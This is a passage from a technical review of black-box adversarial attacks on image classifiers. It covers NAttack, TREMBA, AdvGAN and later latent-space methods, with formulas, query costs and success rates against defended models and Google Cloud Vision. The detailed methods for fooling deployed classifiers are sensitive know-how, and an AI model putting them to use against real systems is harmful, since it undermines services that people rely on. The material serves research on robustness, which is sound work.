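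For example, suppose the loss f depends on a single pixel value, and is 1 below 0.55 and 0 from there on. If the current value is 0.5, the gradient of f is zero. The NES attack, which Ilyas and colleagues ran with σ = 0.001, would draw all its samples from the flat part and get no information about which way to move. A Gaussian centred on the same value with a standard deviation of 0.05 puts 16% of its samples beyond the step. Moving its mean to the right raises that percentage, so J decreases in that direction even though f is flat around 0.5. Some defences create steps like this, including thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a code for one of a few brightness levels.

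A low average loss does not guarantee that most samples succeed. An average of 0.01 could mean that 99 samples in 100 fool the model and the other one has a loss of 1, or that every sample narrowly fails. The attacker therefore still has to draw samples and test them until one works.

### From Gaussian noise to a permitted image

NAttack draws its samples from an ordinary Gaussian and then maps each one into S. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, one sample takes four steps:

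1. Draw z = μ + σξ, where μ is the current mean and ξ is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Turn z into an image with g(z) = ½(tanh(z) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the perturbation δ = g(z) − x₀ and clip it to the bound. Under an L∞ bound this limits each value to the range from −ε to ε, and under an L2 bound it shortens δ if δ is too long.
4. Query the target model with x₀ + δ.

The search should start around the original image x₀, so NAttack initializes μ near z₀ = artanh(2x₀ − 1), the point that g maps to x₀.

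Two of the formulas that Li and colleagues print need correcting. They write arctan where the inverse of tanh, artanh, is required. For a pixel value of 0.9, arctan would start the search at 0.79, an error more than three times the bound of 0.031 that they use in most of their tests. They also define the L∞ clip as min(δ, ε), which limits increases but lets a pixel darken without limit. The correct clip is max(−ε, min(δ, ε)). (Values of exactly 0 or 1 need a small shift inwards as well, because artanh is infinite there.)

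For a pixel value of 0.6, with σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.031, the starting point is artanh(0.2) = 0.203. A noise value of −0.5 gives z = 0.153 and g(z) = 0.576, a change of −0.024, which is within the bound. A noise value of 1 gives z = 0.303 and g(z) = 0.647, a change of 0.047, which clipping reduces to 0.031.

Clipping is common with these settings, which Li and colleagues use. For a mid-grey value, σ = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the image, so 54% of the noise is clipped before any learning. Near black and white, tanh is flatter, so the noise is much weaker. The search distribution is very wide compared with the region it has to cover, which helps with stepped losses but leaves most mid-tones noisy.

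On ImageNet, z still has only 3,072 values, and bilinear interpolation enlarges it to full size, as in ZOO. The printed formula enlarges z itself, which could only produce a blurred photograph. The scheme makes sense if the attack enlarges only the offset from the starting point and adds it to artanh(2x₀ − 1) at full resolution.

### Moving the mean

In each round, NAttack draws b samples, queries the target model with all of them and obtains the losses f₁, …, f_b. It standardises them by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

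f̂_i = (f_i − mean(f)) / sd(f)

Then it applies the NES formula to the standardised losses, with learning rate η:

μ ← μ − (η/(bσ)) · Σ f̂_i ξ_i

As an example of one round in one dimension, suppose that μ = 0, σ = 0.1 and η = 0.008, and that the four noise values 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 give losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5. The losses have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.158, so the standardised losses are −1.265, 1.265, −0.632 and 0.632. Multiplying each by its noise value and adding the results gives −3.162. The update subtracts η/(bσ) times this sum from the mean. With b = 4, that factor is 0.008/0.4 = 0.02, so the mean moves from 0 to about 0.063, towards the positive noise values, which had the lower losses.

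Standardising the losses removes their scale, so losses ten times as large would have moved the mean by the same amount. Adam also removes this scale in AutoZOOM. Li and colleagues report that standardising lets the attack converge with a constant learning rate, whereas the NES attack needs a more elaborate schedule.

Subtracting the mean loss also lets NAttack do without the opposite pairs of samples that the NES attack uses. Both methods cancel the large term that all the losses share, but pairs use two queries for each direction, while NAttack can use a new direction for every query. However, curvature in the loss affects NAttack's estimate more, because opposite pairs would also cancel part of its effect.

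In 3,072 dimensions, most of each step is noise. If the loss is roughly linear over the region the samples cover, the earlier formula for averages of random directions applies, and 300 samples capture about 9% of the gradient's squared length. The cosine between the step and the direction of steepest descent is then about 0.3. Over many rounds, the downhill components of the steps add up and the noise largely cancels.

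NAttack learns only the mean, μ, of its distribution. Li and colleagues introduce both the mean and the variance as unknowns, but they choose σ by grid search and use the same value in every direction. The distribution is therefore a single learned latent vector plus noise of fixed width.

### Which change raised the success rate

Li and colleagues turned the NES attack into NAttack one step at a time and measured the success rate on two defended CIFAR-10 classifiers. One combines thermometer encoding with adversarial training (training the classifier on adversarial examples). The other uses stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which randomly switches off some of the network's neurons.

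| Version of the attack | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | SAP |
|---|---|---|
| NES attack | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| with the projection inside the loss | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| with the tanh mapping as well | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| with standardised losses as well | 90.9% | 100% |
| NAttack | 91.2% | 100% |

The NES attack projects the image back into the permitted region after each step. NAttack puts the projection inside the loss instead, so it clips every sample before querying but never clips the mean of the distribution. Li and colleagues argue that this is more stable. One plausible reason is that an unclipped mean accumulates updates from earlier rounds, so a pixel that many rounds have pushed brighter stays at its limit even if one noisy round pushes it darker.

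The tanh mapping brought the largest gain, 28.6 percentage points on the harder model. The mapping keeps all values in the valid range and weakens the noise near black and white, but the experiment does not separate these effects. The experiment also adds the changes in only one order, and the tanh mapping might have contributed less if it had come first. None of NAttack's improvement on these models comes from dimension reduction, AutoZOOM's main idea, because on CIFAR-10 the latent vector is as large as the image.

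### Tests on defended models

The main experiment covers 13 defended classifiers and two undefended ones, ten for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. For each defence, Li and colleagues kept the dataset and bound from the paper that proposed it. They allowed up to 180,000 queries per image, in 600 rounds of 300 samples. NAttack succeeded on every image for six of the defences and on more than 90% for five others. The table shows a selection of the results alongside those of BPDA, a white-box attack that uses the model's own gradients and replaces any part of the model that has no gradient with a smooth approximation.

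| Defence | Dataset | White-box attack | NES attack | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46.9% | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Adversarially trained Bayesian network | CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | not tested | 75.3% |
| Training against a generator of perturbations | CIFAR-10 | 48.9% | 53.7% | 98.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 100% | 45.9% | 96.5% |
| Pixel deflection (swaps random pixels with neighbours, then filters) | ImageNet | 97.0% | 8.5% | 100% |
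| None (Inception-v3) | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |

NAttack, a black-box attack, beat a white-box attack on several defences, which is surprising because an attacker with the weights could run NAttack too. These defences probably hide or distort the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, so a method that follows gradients gets stuck. Adversarial training, which changes the classifier's decision boundaries, resisted both attacks about equally well.

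NAttack needed extra tuning to reach its highest success rates. With the standard settings, it defeated most of the defences but succeeded on only about 90% of the images for the others. Li and colleagues then adjusted the learning rate and the number of samples for the remaining images, so 180,000 queries is not a strict limit for the reported attacks.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) supports the main finding in an independent comparison that allowed each attack 20,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031). The adversarially trained classifier classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% under the NES attack and to 48.6% under NAttack, almost as low as under an iterative white-box attack (48.3%). NAttack was nearly as effective as in the original test, with a ninth of the queries. On an undefended classifier,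 NES and NAttack both reduced accuracy to zero.

The benchmark and the original paper report different results for random self-ensemble, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. Li and colleagues report 100% success against it. In the benchmark, NAttack lowered accuracy from 86.1% on clean images to 48.6%. The NES attack lowered it only to 79.7%, while the white-box attack lowered it to 23.5%. The benchmark's smaller query budget may explain much of the difference from the original result. It may also matter that a randomised classifier sometimes errs by chance, and an attack that stops at the first wrong answer counts such an error as a success.

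Li and colleagues also tested whether adversarial images made for one defended classifier fool another. The images transferred less often than they usually do between undefended classifiers, and NAttack's images transferred less well than those of the white-box attack. An attacker who relies on a surrogate model is therefore less likely to succeed when the target is defended.

### Where the query advantage holds

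Li and colleagues compared the average number of queries per successfully attacked image at different success rates on six defended models. NAttack needed fewer queries than the NES attack at most success rates, and the gap widened as the success rate rose. The exception was SAP, where NAttack needed fewer only at success rates above 80%.

NAttack is no longer among the most query-efficient attacks on undefended models. In *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, Li and Chen (2020) ran several attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. NAttack succeeded on 99.5% of images with a mean of 524 queries. Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and learns no distribution, succeeded on 99.7% with a mean of 237 queries.

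An average of 524 queries also leaves little time for learning. If the attack drew the standard 300 samples per round, it finished on average during the second round, after updating the mean only once. In *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021) tested three search methods on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, all using noise enlarged from 32×32×3. The median query counts were only 17 to 21, and they concluded that random noise alone was often enough at this bound and above. Low average query counts on undefended ImageNet models are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack learns its distribution. Defended models, tighter bounds and targeted attacks are better tests.

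NAttack's running time also depends on the image size. Against SAP on CIFAR-10, it took 29 seconds per image, slightly less than the white-box attack. Against random resizing and padding on ImageNet, it took 71 seconds, compared with 3.5 for the white-box attack, and a difficult ImageNet photograph could take about an hour.

### Predicting the starting mean

The starting mean strongly affects how long NAttack takes. With a good one, NAttack often succeeds in fewer than 100 rounds. Li and colleagues therefore train a regression network to predict a suitable mean from the clean image.

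To obtain training data, they run NAttack on many training images and keep the pairs of original and adversarial image. For each pair they compute the offset in latent space,

artanh(2x_adv − 1) − artanh(2x₀ − 1)

and train the network to predict it with the smallest squared error. The network is an image-segmentation model with its last two layers changed so that it outputs 32×32×3 values. It is the only part of NAttack that carries anything over from one image to another, and the attacks that supply its training pairs cost queries that the reported savings leave out.

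Li and colleagues tested the predicted starting mean on ImageNet with 40 samples per round instead of 300. It raised the success rate from 82% to 91.9%. It also cut the average time of a successful attack from 70.8 to 48.2 seconds on the classifier with random resizing and padding. These averages may understate the time saved because they cover only successful attacks, and the images that can be attacked successfully only with the predicted mean are probably harder than the rest. Li and colleagues did not report how many queries the predicted mean saves.

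The squared error limits how good the prediction can be, because an image usually has many adversarial perturbations, which may have little in common, and the network tends to predict their average. The average of two successful perturbations may not fool the classifier, so the prediction is more useful as a starting point than as an attack.

### Richer distributions for single images

Li and colleagues used a Gaussian of equal width in all directions, the simplest choice, and left open which family of distributions describes adversarial examples best. Several later methods learn more, such as a separate width for each pixel or probabilities for each possible change.

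Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* that no distribution can have a better average loss than its best single point. An attack that learns the width and optimises only the average loss will therefore shrink the distribution to that point. A fixed σ stops the Gaussian from shrinking, but clipping can still make the samples nearly identical. For example, once the mean for a mid-grey pixel is 0.3 above its starting point, clipping sets more than 99% of the samples to the upper limit. *Adversarial Distributional Training* instead adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and learns a mean and a width for every pixel value.

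It does this with full access to the model's gradients and uses the samples to train more robust classifiers, as Li and colleagues had suggested. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest of several attacks was 50.6%, up from 48.3% with ordinary adversarial training. A more flexible distribution, which a neural network produced from random input without an explicit formula, did no better (49.8%). The networks that produced distributions for all images also gave weaker attacks than a distribution fitted to each image separately. An undefended classifier was still 9 to 10% accurate against the networks' attacks, compared with 0% against the separate fits.

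In *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) dropped the Gaussian in one version of their method. Strong L∞ perturbations tend to move every pixel by the full +ε or −ε, so this version learns the probability of +ε for each small tile of the image. The best solution is again a single perturbation, with every probability at 0 or 1. Reaching it would require infinite parameter values, so Meunier et al. favour search methods that adapt their step size quickly. With a limit of 10,000 queries, their untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded for up to 99.2% of images, with a mean of 630 queries.

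Qiu and colleagues also tested CMA-ES, a search method that learns the shape of its Gaussian, including which values tend to change together. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, CMA-ES succeeded on 99.87% of images with a mean of 294 queries, and NES succeeded on 89.83% with a mean of 1,496, counting each failed attack as 10,000 queries, the limit. In targeted attacks, CMA-ES succeeded on 77% of images and NES on 4%. This is weak evidence that learning the shape helps, because CMA-ES drew 25 samples per round and NES only one, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that the larger number of samples made the difference. A full covariance matrix for 3,072 values also has about 4.7 million separate entries, far more than 10,000 queries can determine.

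Li and Chen use a richer distribution for another purpose, to make the perturbation harder to see. An L∞ bound limits how much each pixel changes but not how noticeable the overall pattern is. Their loss therefore adds a penalty for visible distortion:

L = margin + λ · distortion

They usually measure distortion as 1 − SSIM, where SSIM is a standard score for how well an altered image preserves the original's structure. In their preferred version, each pixel has three learned probabilities, for changes of −ε, 0 and +ε, and its three colour channels change together.

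In each step, the attack takes the best perturbation so far, redraws about 1% of its pixels from the learned distribution and queries the target model with the result. It makes the sampled values more probable if the loss is lower than the best so far and less probable if it is higher. The attack can compute the distortion itself, so the penalty requires no queries or gradient. Because each candidate keeps most of the best perturbation so far, the method is closer to a guided local search than to NAttack, which draws whole perturbations from a distribution.

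The results on ResNet-50 show what a less visible perturbation costs:

| Weight λ | Success rate | Distortion (1 − SSIM) | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.091 | 356 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.076 | 401 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 0.036 | 1,395 |
| 200 | 92.2% | 0.025 | 2,534 |
| adjusted by line search | 100% | 0.009 | 7,678 |

Replacing the learned probabilities with a Gaussian of equal width, as in NAttack, raised the distortion at λ = 10 from 0.076 to 0.118 and the mean number of queries from 401 to 426. The free-form distribution therefore clearly improved the images' appearance but saved few queries. Using finer steps between −ε and ε reduced the distortion slightly, but the attack needed more queries and sometimes failed.

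Adding the same penalty to NAttack only reduced its distortion on Inception-v3 from 0.133 to 0.128, while Li and Chen's method reached 0.075. The fixed width of NAttack's distribution is a likely reason. NAttack keeps adding noise to every pixel, whereas a distribution that gives zero its own probability can learn to leave pixels unchanged, for example in a patch of clear sky. Li and Chen's method again needed more queries, 731 compared with 524 for NAttack without the penalty.

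Li and Chen also showed pairs of adversarial images to ten people, who judged the one from the new method less distorted 82% of the time. The new method's images came from its line-search version, which on Inception-v3 takes about 14 times as many queries as NAttack.

None of these attacks guarantees in advance how often a sample will succeed. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) require such a guarantee in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*. They look for a distribution around each image whose samples fool the target model with at least a chosen probability. Their attack uses only the predicted labels. It queries the model with many samples, counts the wrong answers and computes a lower confidence bound on the success rate. The attacker can then draw new adversarial images without testing each one.

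## Training a generator on a surrogate model: TREMBA

TREMBA, short for "transferable embedding based black-box attack", trains its decoder using classifiers that the attacker owns. AutoZOOM's decoder, by contrast, learns only from photographs, and NAttack starts almost from scratch with each new image. Before the attack begins, TREMBA's decoder already produces perturbations that fool several neural networks. The attacker then searches among them for one that also fools the target model.

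### The first perturbation generators

Networks that output perturbations are older than TREMBA. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to turn an image into an adversarial one in a single pass. One term of the loss penalised the difference between the original and altered images, and a second compared the target model's output with a desired output, in which the chosen class came first and the remaining classes kept their order. Training on the second term requires back-propagating through the target model, so the attacker needs its weights.

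In a footnote, Baluja and Fischer suggest a black-box alternative, reinforcement learning with a reward based on the target model's outputs, but they did not test it. It would probably need a very large number of queries. Their white-box training for a single ImageNet class took 6,400 steps of 20 images, which would be 128,000 queries at one query per image. The actual number would be higher because a reward carries much less information than a gradient.

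These networks also transferred poorly. On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained one network for each digit. The networks made the classifier used in training predict the chosen digit for 82.5% of images, but made four other classifiers do so for only 7.7% to 28.9%. One of the four differed from the training classifier only in its random starting weights. Training on three classifiers at once raised the success rates on the two remaining classifiers from 15.7% and 28.9% to 34.7% and 64.1%. The loss probably explains part of the weakness. It rewards the smallest change that puts the chosen class moderately ahead, which leaves little margin when the classifier changes.

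*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which trains a generator against a classifier and a discriminator, a network that tries to tell altered images from real ones. In the black-box version, the attacker lacks the target model's weights, so they first train a local classifier to reproduce the model's outputs, a process known as distillation, and then train the generator on this copy.

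When the copy was trained only on the target model's answers to ordinary images, the attack succeeded on 30.7% to 87.3% of images for three MNIST classifiers and on 10.3% and 13.3% for two CIFAR-10 classifiers. A copy can match the target model on ordinary images and still respond differently to altered ones, which it was not trained on. Xiao and colleagues therefore alternated between updating the generator against the current copy and retraining the copy on the target model's answers to the generator's latest images. This raised the success rates to between 90.1% and 94.0% on MNIST and to 78.5% and 81.8% on CIFAR-10.

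Xiao and colleagues give no query counts, but each round of this procedure sends a new set of altered images to the target model. With N training images and R rounds, the total is about N(R + 1) queries, so 10,000 images and ten rounds would take 110,000. Once trained, the generator can attack any number of images without more queries, but the attacker must repeat the process for every new target model, which Huang and Zhang consider impractical for real applications. TREMBA doesn't train its generator on the target model's outputs, so the same generator can be used against many targets.

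### Training the generator

TREMBA's generator G consists of an encoder E, which compresses the image x to a latent vector z, and a decoder D, which expands z to the size of the image. Thus G(x) = D(E(x)), and the perturbation is

δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no value of δ can exceed the bound ε, and the attack never has to clip it. With ε = 0.03125, the bound in most of the experiments, a decoder output of 0.5 changes a pixel value by 0.0144 and an output of 3 changes it by 0.0311. At an output of 3, the slope of tanh is about 1% of its slope at zero, so small changes to the latent vector hardly affect values that are already close to the bound.

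The generator trains on images with known classes. For untargeted attacks, its loss on an image of class y is

L = max( F_y(x + δ) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x + δ), −κ )

and for attacks on a target class t it is

L = max( max over j ≠ t of F_j(x + δ) − F_t(x + δ), −κ )

Here F_j is the surrogate's logit for class j, its raw score before conversion to a probability. Each log-probability is the logit minus an amount that is the same for every class, so a difference of logits equals a difference of log-probabilities. This is therefore the same margin as in earlier attacks, except that it is cut off at −κ.

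The parameter κ controls how far past the surrogate's decision boundary the training pushes. With κ = 0, which AdvGAN uses, an image stops contributing to the training as soon as the surrogate misclassifies it. The perturbation may then only just cross the surrogate's boundary and fail to cross the target model's, which could be slightly further away. With a larger κ, an image keeps contributing until the wrong class leads by that amount. A lead of 5 makes the wrong class about 148 times as probable as the next most probable class. Huang and Zhang set κ to 200 and report that any large value works well. A lead of 200 would correspond to a ratio of about 10^87, so nearly all images probably kept contributing throughout the training.

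For ImageNet, Huang and Zhang combined four surrogates (VGG16, ResNet18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet) into one source model. They trained the generator on 49,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and kept the other 1,000 for testing attacks. The encoder reduces a 224×224 colour image to eight 14×14 grids of numbers, so the latent vector has 1,568 values, about 1% of the 150,528 in the image.

This decoder has about 486,000 weights in the layers that Huang and Zhang list, compared with roughly 3,200 in AutoZOOM's. In a targeted attack, TREMBA's decoder uses all its weights for a single class, so it has room to learn what that class looks like to a classifier. Huang and Zhang see patterns like fish scales in perturbations aimed at "tench", a freshwater fish, and feathers in those aimed at birds. They expect such patterns to transfer better than the noise-like perturbations of ordinary white-box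 attacks, because different classifiers rely on similar features. Similarly, one of Baluja and Fischer's networks learned to add nearly the same piece of a soccer ball to every photograph.

### Searching over the latent vector

Once the generator is ready, the attack no longer uses the surrogates. It starts at z = E(x), decodes this vector into a perturbation and queries the target model with the result. If that fails, it runs NES on the latent vector instead of the pixels. In each round it draws b noise vectors ξ_k and queries the target model with the images

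x + ε · tanh(D(z + σξ_k))

The attack then uses the resulting margin losses L_k to update z by the same rule as NAttack's mean, but without standardising the losses:

z ← z − (η/(bσ)) · Σ L_k ξ_k

Huang and Zhang use b = 20 and add momentum and a decreasing learning rate η. They follow the estimated gradient instead of its signs, and they make the same change to the pixel-space NES attack they compare against because it strengthens that attack.

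The bound ε can change after training because it only multiplies the decoder's output. Huang and Zhang reused a generator trained at ε = 0.03125 for attacks at 0.02 and 0.04, and TREMBA still did better than the other attacks.

Latent vectors close to E(x) are probably worth trying because the same decoder must turn the latent vectors of all 49,000 training images into effective perturbations, so other vectors in the same region probably decode to similar patterns. Training doesn't directly ensure this, since it only requires each image's own latent vector to produce a successful perturbation, and the published procedure adds no noise to z. Huang and Zhang give a related explanation, that adversarial perturbations occupy small, concentrated regions of pixel space but spread much more widely in the latent space. They don't measure how much of either space is adversarial.

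### Results on undefended models

The ImageNet targets were VGG19, ResNet34, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, none of which was a surrogate. Each attack was limited to 50,000 queries per image. To test whether the surrogates could help in a simpler way, Huang and Zhang also computed perturbations on the same four surrogates with projected gradient descent (PGD) and used them as starting points for NES in pixel space and for P-RGF. P-RGF, an attack by Cheng and colleagues, biases random directions towards the surrogate's gradient.

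The table shows the mean number of queries for targeted attacks on the class "tench". If an attack succeeded on fewer images than the most successful attack, its mean includes 50,000 queries for each image in the shortfall.

| Attack | VGG19 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 12,283 | 14,418 | 12,538 | 10,276 |
| NES from a transferred perturbation | 6,854 | 8,737 | 8,627 | 9,375 |
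| P-RGF from a transferred perturbation | 2,262 | 6,309 | 7,263 | 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 853 | 1,206 | 1,124 | 1,210 |

TREMBA needed seven to eight times fewer queries than NES started from a transferred perturbation, and it had the highest success rate on every model (96.4% to 99.2%). Its advantage over P-RGF varied much more, from 2.7-fold on VGG19, a close relative of the surrogate VGG16, to 8.3-fold on MobileNetV2. The generator's patterns seem to remain useful on models where the surrogates' gradients are a poor guide. TREMBA also had a higher success rate than the other methods at almost every number of queries for five other target classes, including chameleon, snake and black swan.

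In untargeted attacks at the same bound, TREMBA needed a mean of 61 to 183 queries, compared with 441 to 838 for NES and 130 to 806 for P-RGF, both started from a transferred perturbation. TREMBA succeeded on every image, and the other two on at least 99%. On MNIST, with a generator trained on a single classifier, TREMBA needed 470 to 1,359 queries, about a quarter to three fifths as many as NES needed from a transferred perturbation. Its success rate was slightly lower on two of the three target models.

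### How much comes from the first query

TREMBA could save queries either because its first perturbation already fools the target model, which is pure transfer, or because the latent space makes the later search faster.

The search clearly matters in the attacks on "tench", where means of 853 to 1,210 queries correspond to about 43 to 60 rounds of 20 queries each. Starting pixel-space NES from a transferred perturbation reduces the query count far less. On MobileNetV2, it lowered the mean by only 9%, from 10,276 to 9,375, while TREMBA needed 87% fewer queries than the 9,375. But TREMBA also starts from its own perturbation, which may be better than the one from PGD. Running pixel-space NES from TREMBA's first perturbation would separate the effect of the starting point from that of the search, but Huang and Zhang report no such test.

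For untargeted attacks at looser bounds, the first query can be enough for most images. At ε = 0.05, TREMBA succeeded on every image, with a mean of 8 queries on both VGG19 and MobileNetV2, 19 on DenseNet121 and 27 on ResNet34. If the first query fails, the attack runs at least one round of 20 more, so the image needs at least 21 queries. If the first query fails on a share s of the images, the mean is therefore at least 1 + 20s. A mean of 8 limits s to 35%, so the first query must have succeeded on at least 65% of the images for VGG19 and MobileNetV2. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 10% for DenseNet121 and no useful minimum for ResNet34.

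Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, retested TREMBA at a still looser bound of 16/255, or about 0.063, with a limit of 500 queries. Untargeted attacks took means of 2.4 queries on VGG-19, 5.9 on DenseNet-121 and 7.5 on ResNeXt-50. If they kept the original rounds of 20 queries, the first query succeeded on at least 93%, 75% and 67% of the images, respectively. Targeted attacks took more queries even at this bound, with means of 70 to 100, and succeeded on 85.1% to 90.5% of images.

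The effect of the number of samples per round supports the same conclusion. In untargeted attacks on DenseNet121 at ε = 0.03125, increasing the number from 10 to 50 raised TREMBA's mean from 150 queries to 299, but reduced the mean for NES started from a transferred perturbation from 915 to 639. NES, which searches in pixel space, starts further from a successful perturbation and benefits from better gradient estimates. TREMBA often starts close to one, so large rounds waste queries. Its average number of rounds fell from about 15 to 6, which was not enough to offset the fivefold increase in samples per round.

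### Ten images on Google Cloud Vision

Huang and Zhang also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for an image. Because the service charges for queries, they used only ten images, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 500 queries each. TREMBA succeeded on nine images with a mean of 8 queries. NES succeeded on seven, whether or not it started from a transferred perturbation, and AutoZOOM succeeded on two.

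Ten images are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If an attack succeeds on nine of ten images, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 56% to almost 100%, and the difference between nine successes and seven could easily be due to chance.

The reported mean of 8 queries also suggests that TREMBA's first query was enough for at least six of its nine successes. If each image used one query plus complete rounds of 20, the only total that gives a mean rounding to 8 is 69, which is nine first queries and three rounds. At most three images therefore needed more than the first query.

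NES from a transferred perturbation did about as well as TREMBA on the first query, although its reported mean was 114 queries and TREMBA's was 8. The gap comes from two images on which TREMBA succeeded and NES did not. The mean counts 500 queries for each of them, which accounts for 111 of the 114. The rest fits seven successes that took 27 queries in total, so six images succeeded on the first query and one needed a single round. P-RGF, which used the same kind of start, succeeded on six images, and by the same count its mean of 167 fits one query per success.

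The test also defined success generously, counting any change in the top label. In one example, TREMBA made the service label a shark "green", which misses the subject of the picture. Huang and Zhang acknowledge that the labels after the transferred NES attack on the same picture were not clearly wrong.

### Whether a smaller latent space explains the saving

TREMBA searches 1,568 values instead of 150,528, so some of its advantage could come from the smaller search space alone. Huang and Zhang tested this by shrinking the search spaces of two other attacks. Reducing AutoZOOM's latent space to 8×8×8 = 512 values, about a third of TREMBA's, lowered its success rates in untargeted attacks on the four ImageNet targets from 94–96% to 64–72%. Matching the dimension of P-RGF's search space to TREMBA's increased P-RGF's mean number of queries on three models and reduced it only on DenseNet121, from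 806 to 610, which is still far more than TREMBA's 172.

A small search space is thus not enough by itself. On VGG19, AutoZOOM needed a mean of 5,184 queries for untargeted attacks, while NES, which searched over all the pixels, needed 924, although some of the difference comes from how failed attacks are counted. In terms of the earlier analysis, a decoder trained only to reconstruct photographs may leave out so much of the target's gradient that the smaller space no longer helps.

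The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of training on surrogates, because the two decoders also differ in architecture. Huang and Zhang found their own network unsuitable for AutoZOOM, so they used the much smaller one from the AutoZOOM paper. A cleaner comparison would train the same network twice, once to reconstruct images and once to fool the surrogates. Their finding hints at the outcome, but they give no figures for AutoZOOM with their network.

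Cai and colleagues reduced the search space much further, without a trained generator. Their attack, BASES, uses an ensemble of 20 surrogate models and searches only over the 20 weights that set how much each one counts. For each choice of weights, it runs a white-box attack on the weighted ensemble and queries the target model with the result. In targeted attacks on the three models they also used to retest TREMBA, BASES averaged 1.8 to 3.0 queries and succeeded on 95.9% to 99.7% of images.

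Such a small space works because almost every point in it is a perturbation that already fools many classifiers. On VGG-19, the first query, which weights the surrogates equally, succeeded on 54% of the images, and the search raised this to 96% within 50 queries. BASES succeeded much less often with only four surrogates, the number in Huang and Zhang's experiments. With 20 surrogates, it also needs about 18 seconds on a graphics card to compute each query, whereas TREMBA only has to run its decoder. BASES looks like the better choice for an attacker with many surrogates and few queries.

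### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarially trained classifiers resist TREMBA much better than ordinary ones do, but TREMBA's lead over the next-best attack is larger on them. Its success rate was 9 to 11 percentage points higher, compared with less than 2 in the attacks on "tench". Huang and Zhang ran untargeted attacks at ε = 0.03125 on one adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. TREMBA succeeded on 42.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 49.6% of the ImageNet images. AutoZOOM was next at 33.7% and 38.8%, ahead of NES started from a transferred perturbation. Huang and Zhang suspect that AutoZOOM's smoother perturbations work better against defended models than against ordinary ones.

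The first perturbation was less useful here, since a single pass through a generator has trouble fooling even the surrogate if the surrogate is adversarially trained. Huang and Zhang therefore tried improving the latent vector by gradient descent on the surrogate before the first query:

z₀* = the z that minimises the surrogate's margin loss at x + ε · tanh(D(z))

This step requires no queries. It raised the success rate when few queries were used. Over the whole attack, it reduced the mean number of queries on ImageNet from 5,985 to 4,771, but on CIFAR-10 it increased the mean from 2,528 to 4,994 and slightly lowered the success rate. Evidently, a starting point that is better for the surrogate can be worse for searching the target.

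In both tests the surrogate was adversarially trained, which probably helped. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks, including TREMBA, on defended ImageNet models at the tighter bound of 4/255. Even the most advanced attacks had limited success against simple adversarial training. Using robust models as surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. An attacker who trained TREMBA's generator on ordinary surrogates should therefore expect lower success rates than the 43% and 50% that Huang and Zhang report.

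### The cost of training

Each targeted generator works for only one class, so an attacker who wants to target any ImageNet class would need 1,000 generators. Huang and Zhang trained theirs for 500 epochs (passes through the training set), which for ImageNet means processing 24.5 million images. Training runs each image through the generator and the four surrogates, then propagates gradients back through all of them.

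Training the generator uses no queries to the target model, so the reported mean query counts don't include it. Compared with NES started from a transferred perturbation, a "tench" generator saves about 6,000 to 8,200 queries per image. This may not justify the training for a single photograph, but the attacker can reuse the generator for every photograph they want classified as a tench, and against every target model. Untargeted attacks need only one generator for all classes. Huang and Zhang suggest that a conditional generator, which also takes the target class as input, could replace the separate generators for targeted attacks, but they leave this to future work.

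### Later searches in learned latent spaces

Later attacks also use surrogates to shape a latent space, but change what the latent vector represents. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), *DifAttack* trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that determine an image's appearance from those that make it adversarial. The attack then uses queries to adjust only the adversarial features. TREMBA has no such separation because its decoder outputs only a perturbation.

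JAD, from *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), combines a surrogate-guided generator with a diffusion model in the latent space of an autoencoder. It is designed to produce perturbations that transfer between different architectures. Like *DifAttack*, it trains on pairs of clean and adversarial images, which the attacker makes with white-box attacks on other models. It still requires offline training, which takes 200 epochs. Its experiments use a bound of 16/255, the same as in Cai and colleagues' retest, where most of TREMBA's untargeted successes came from transfer alone.

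*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) presents an evolutionary search through the latent space of a generative model that uses no gradients or surrogate models. This avoids training the generator against classifiers, but the generator then lacks what TREMBA's decoder learns from such training and AutoZOOM's does not. The search therefore has to find adversarial latent vectors using only the target model's outputs.

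## Learning one distribution for many images

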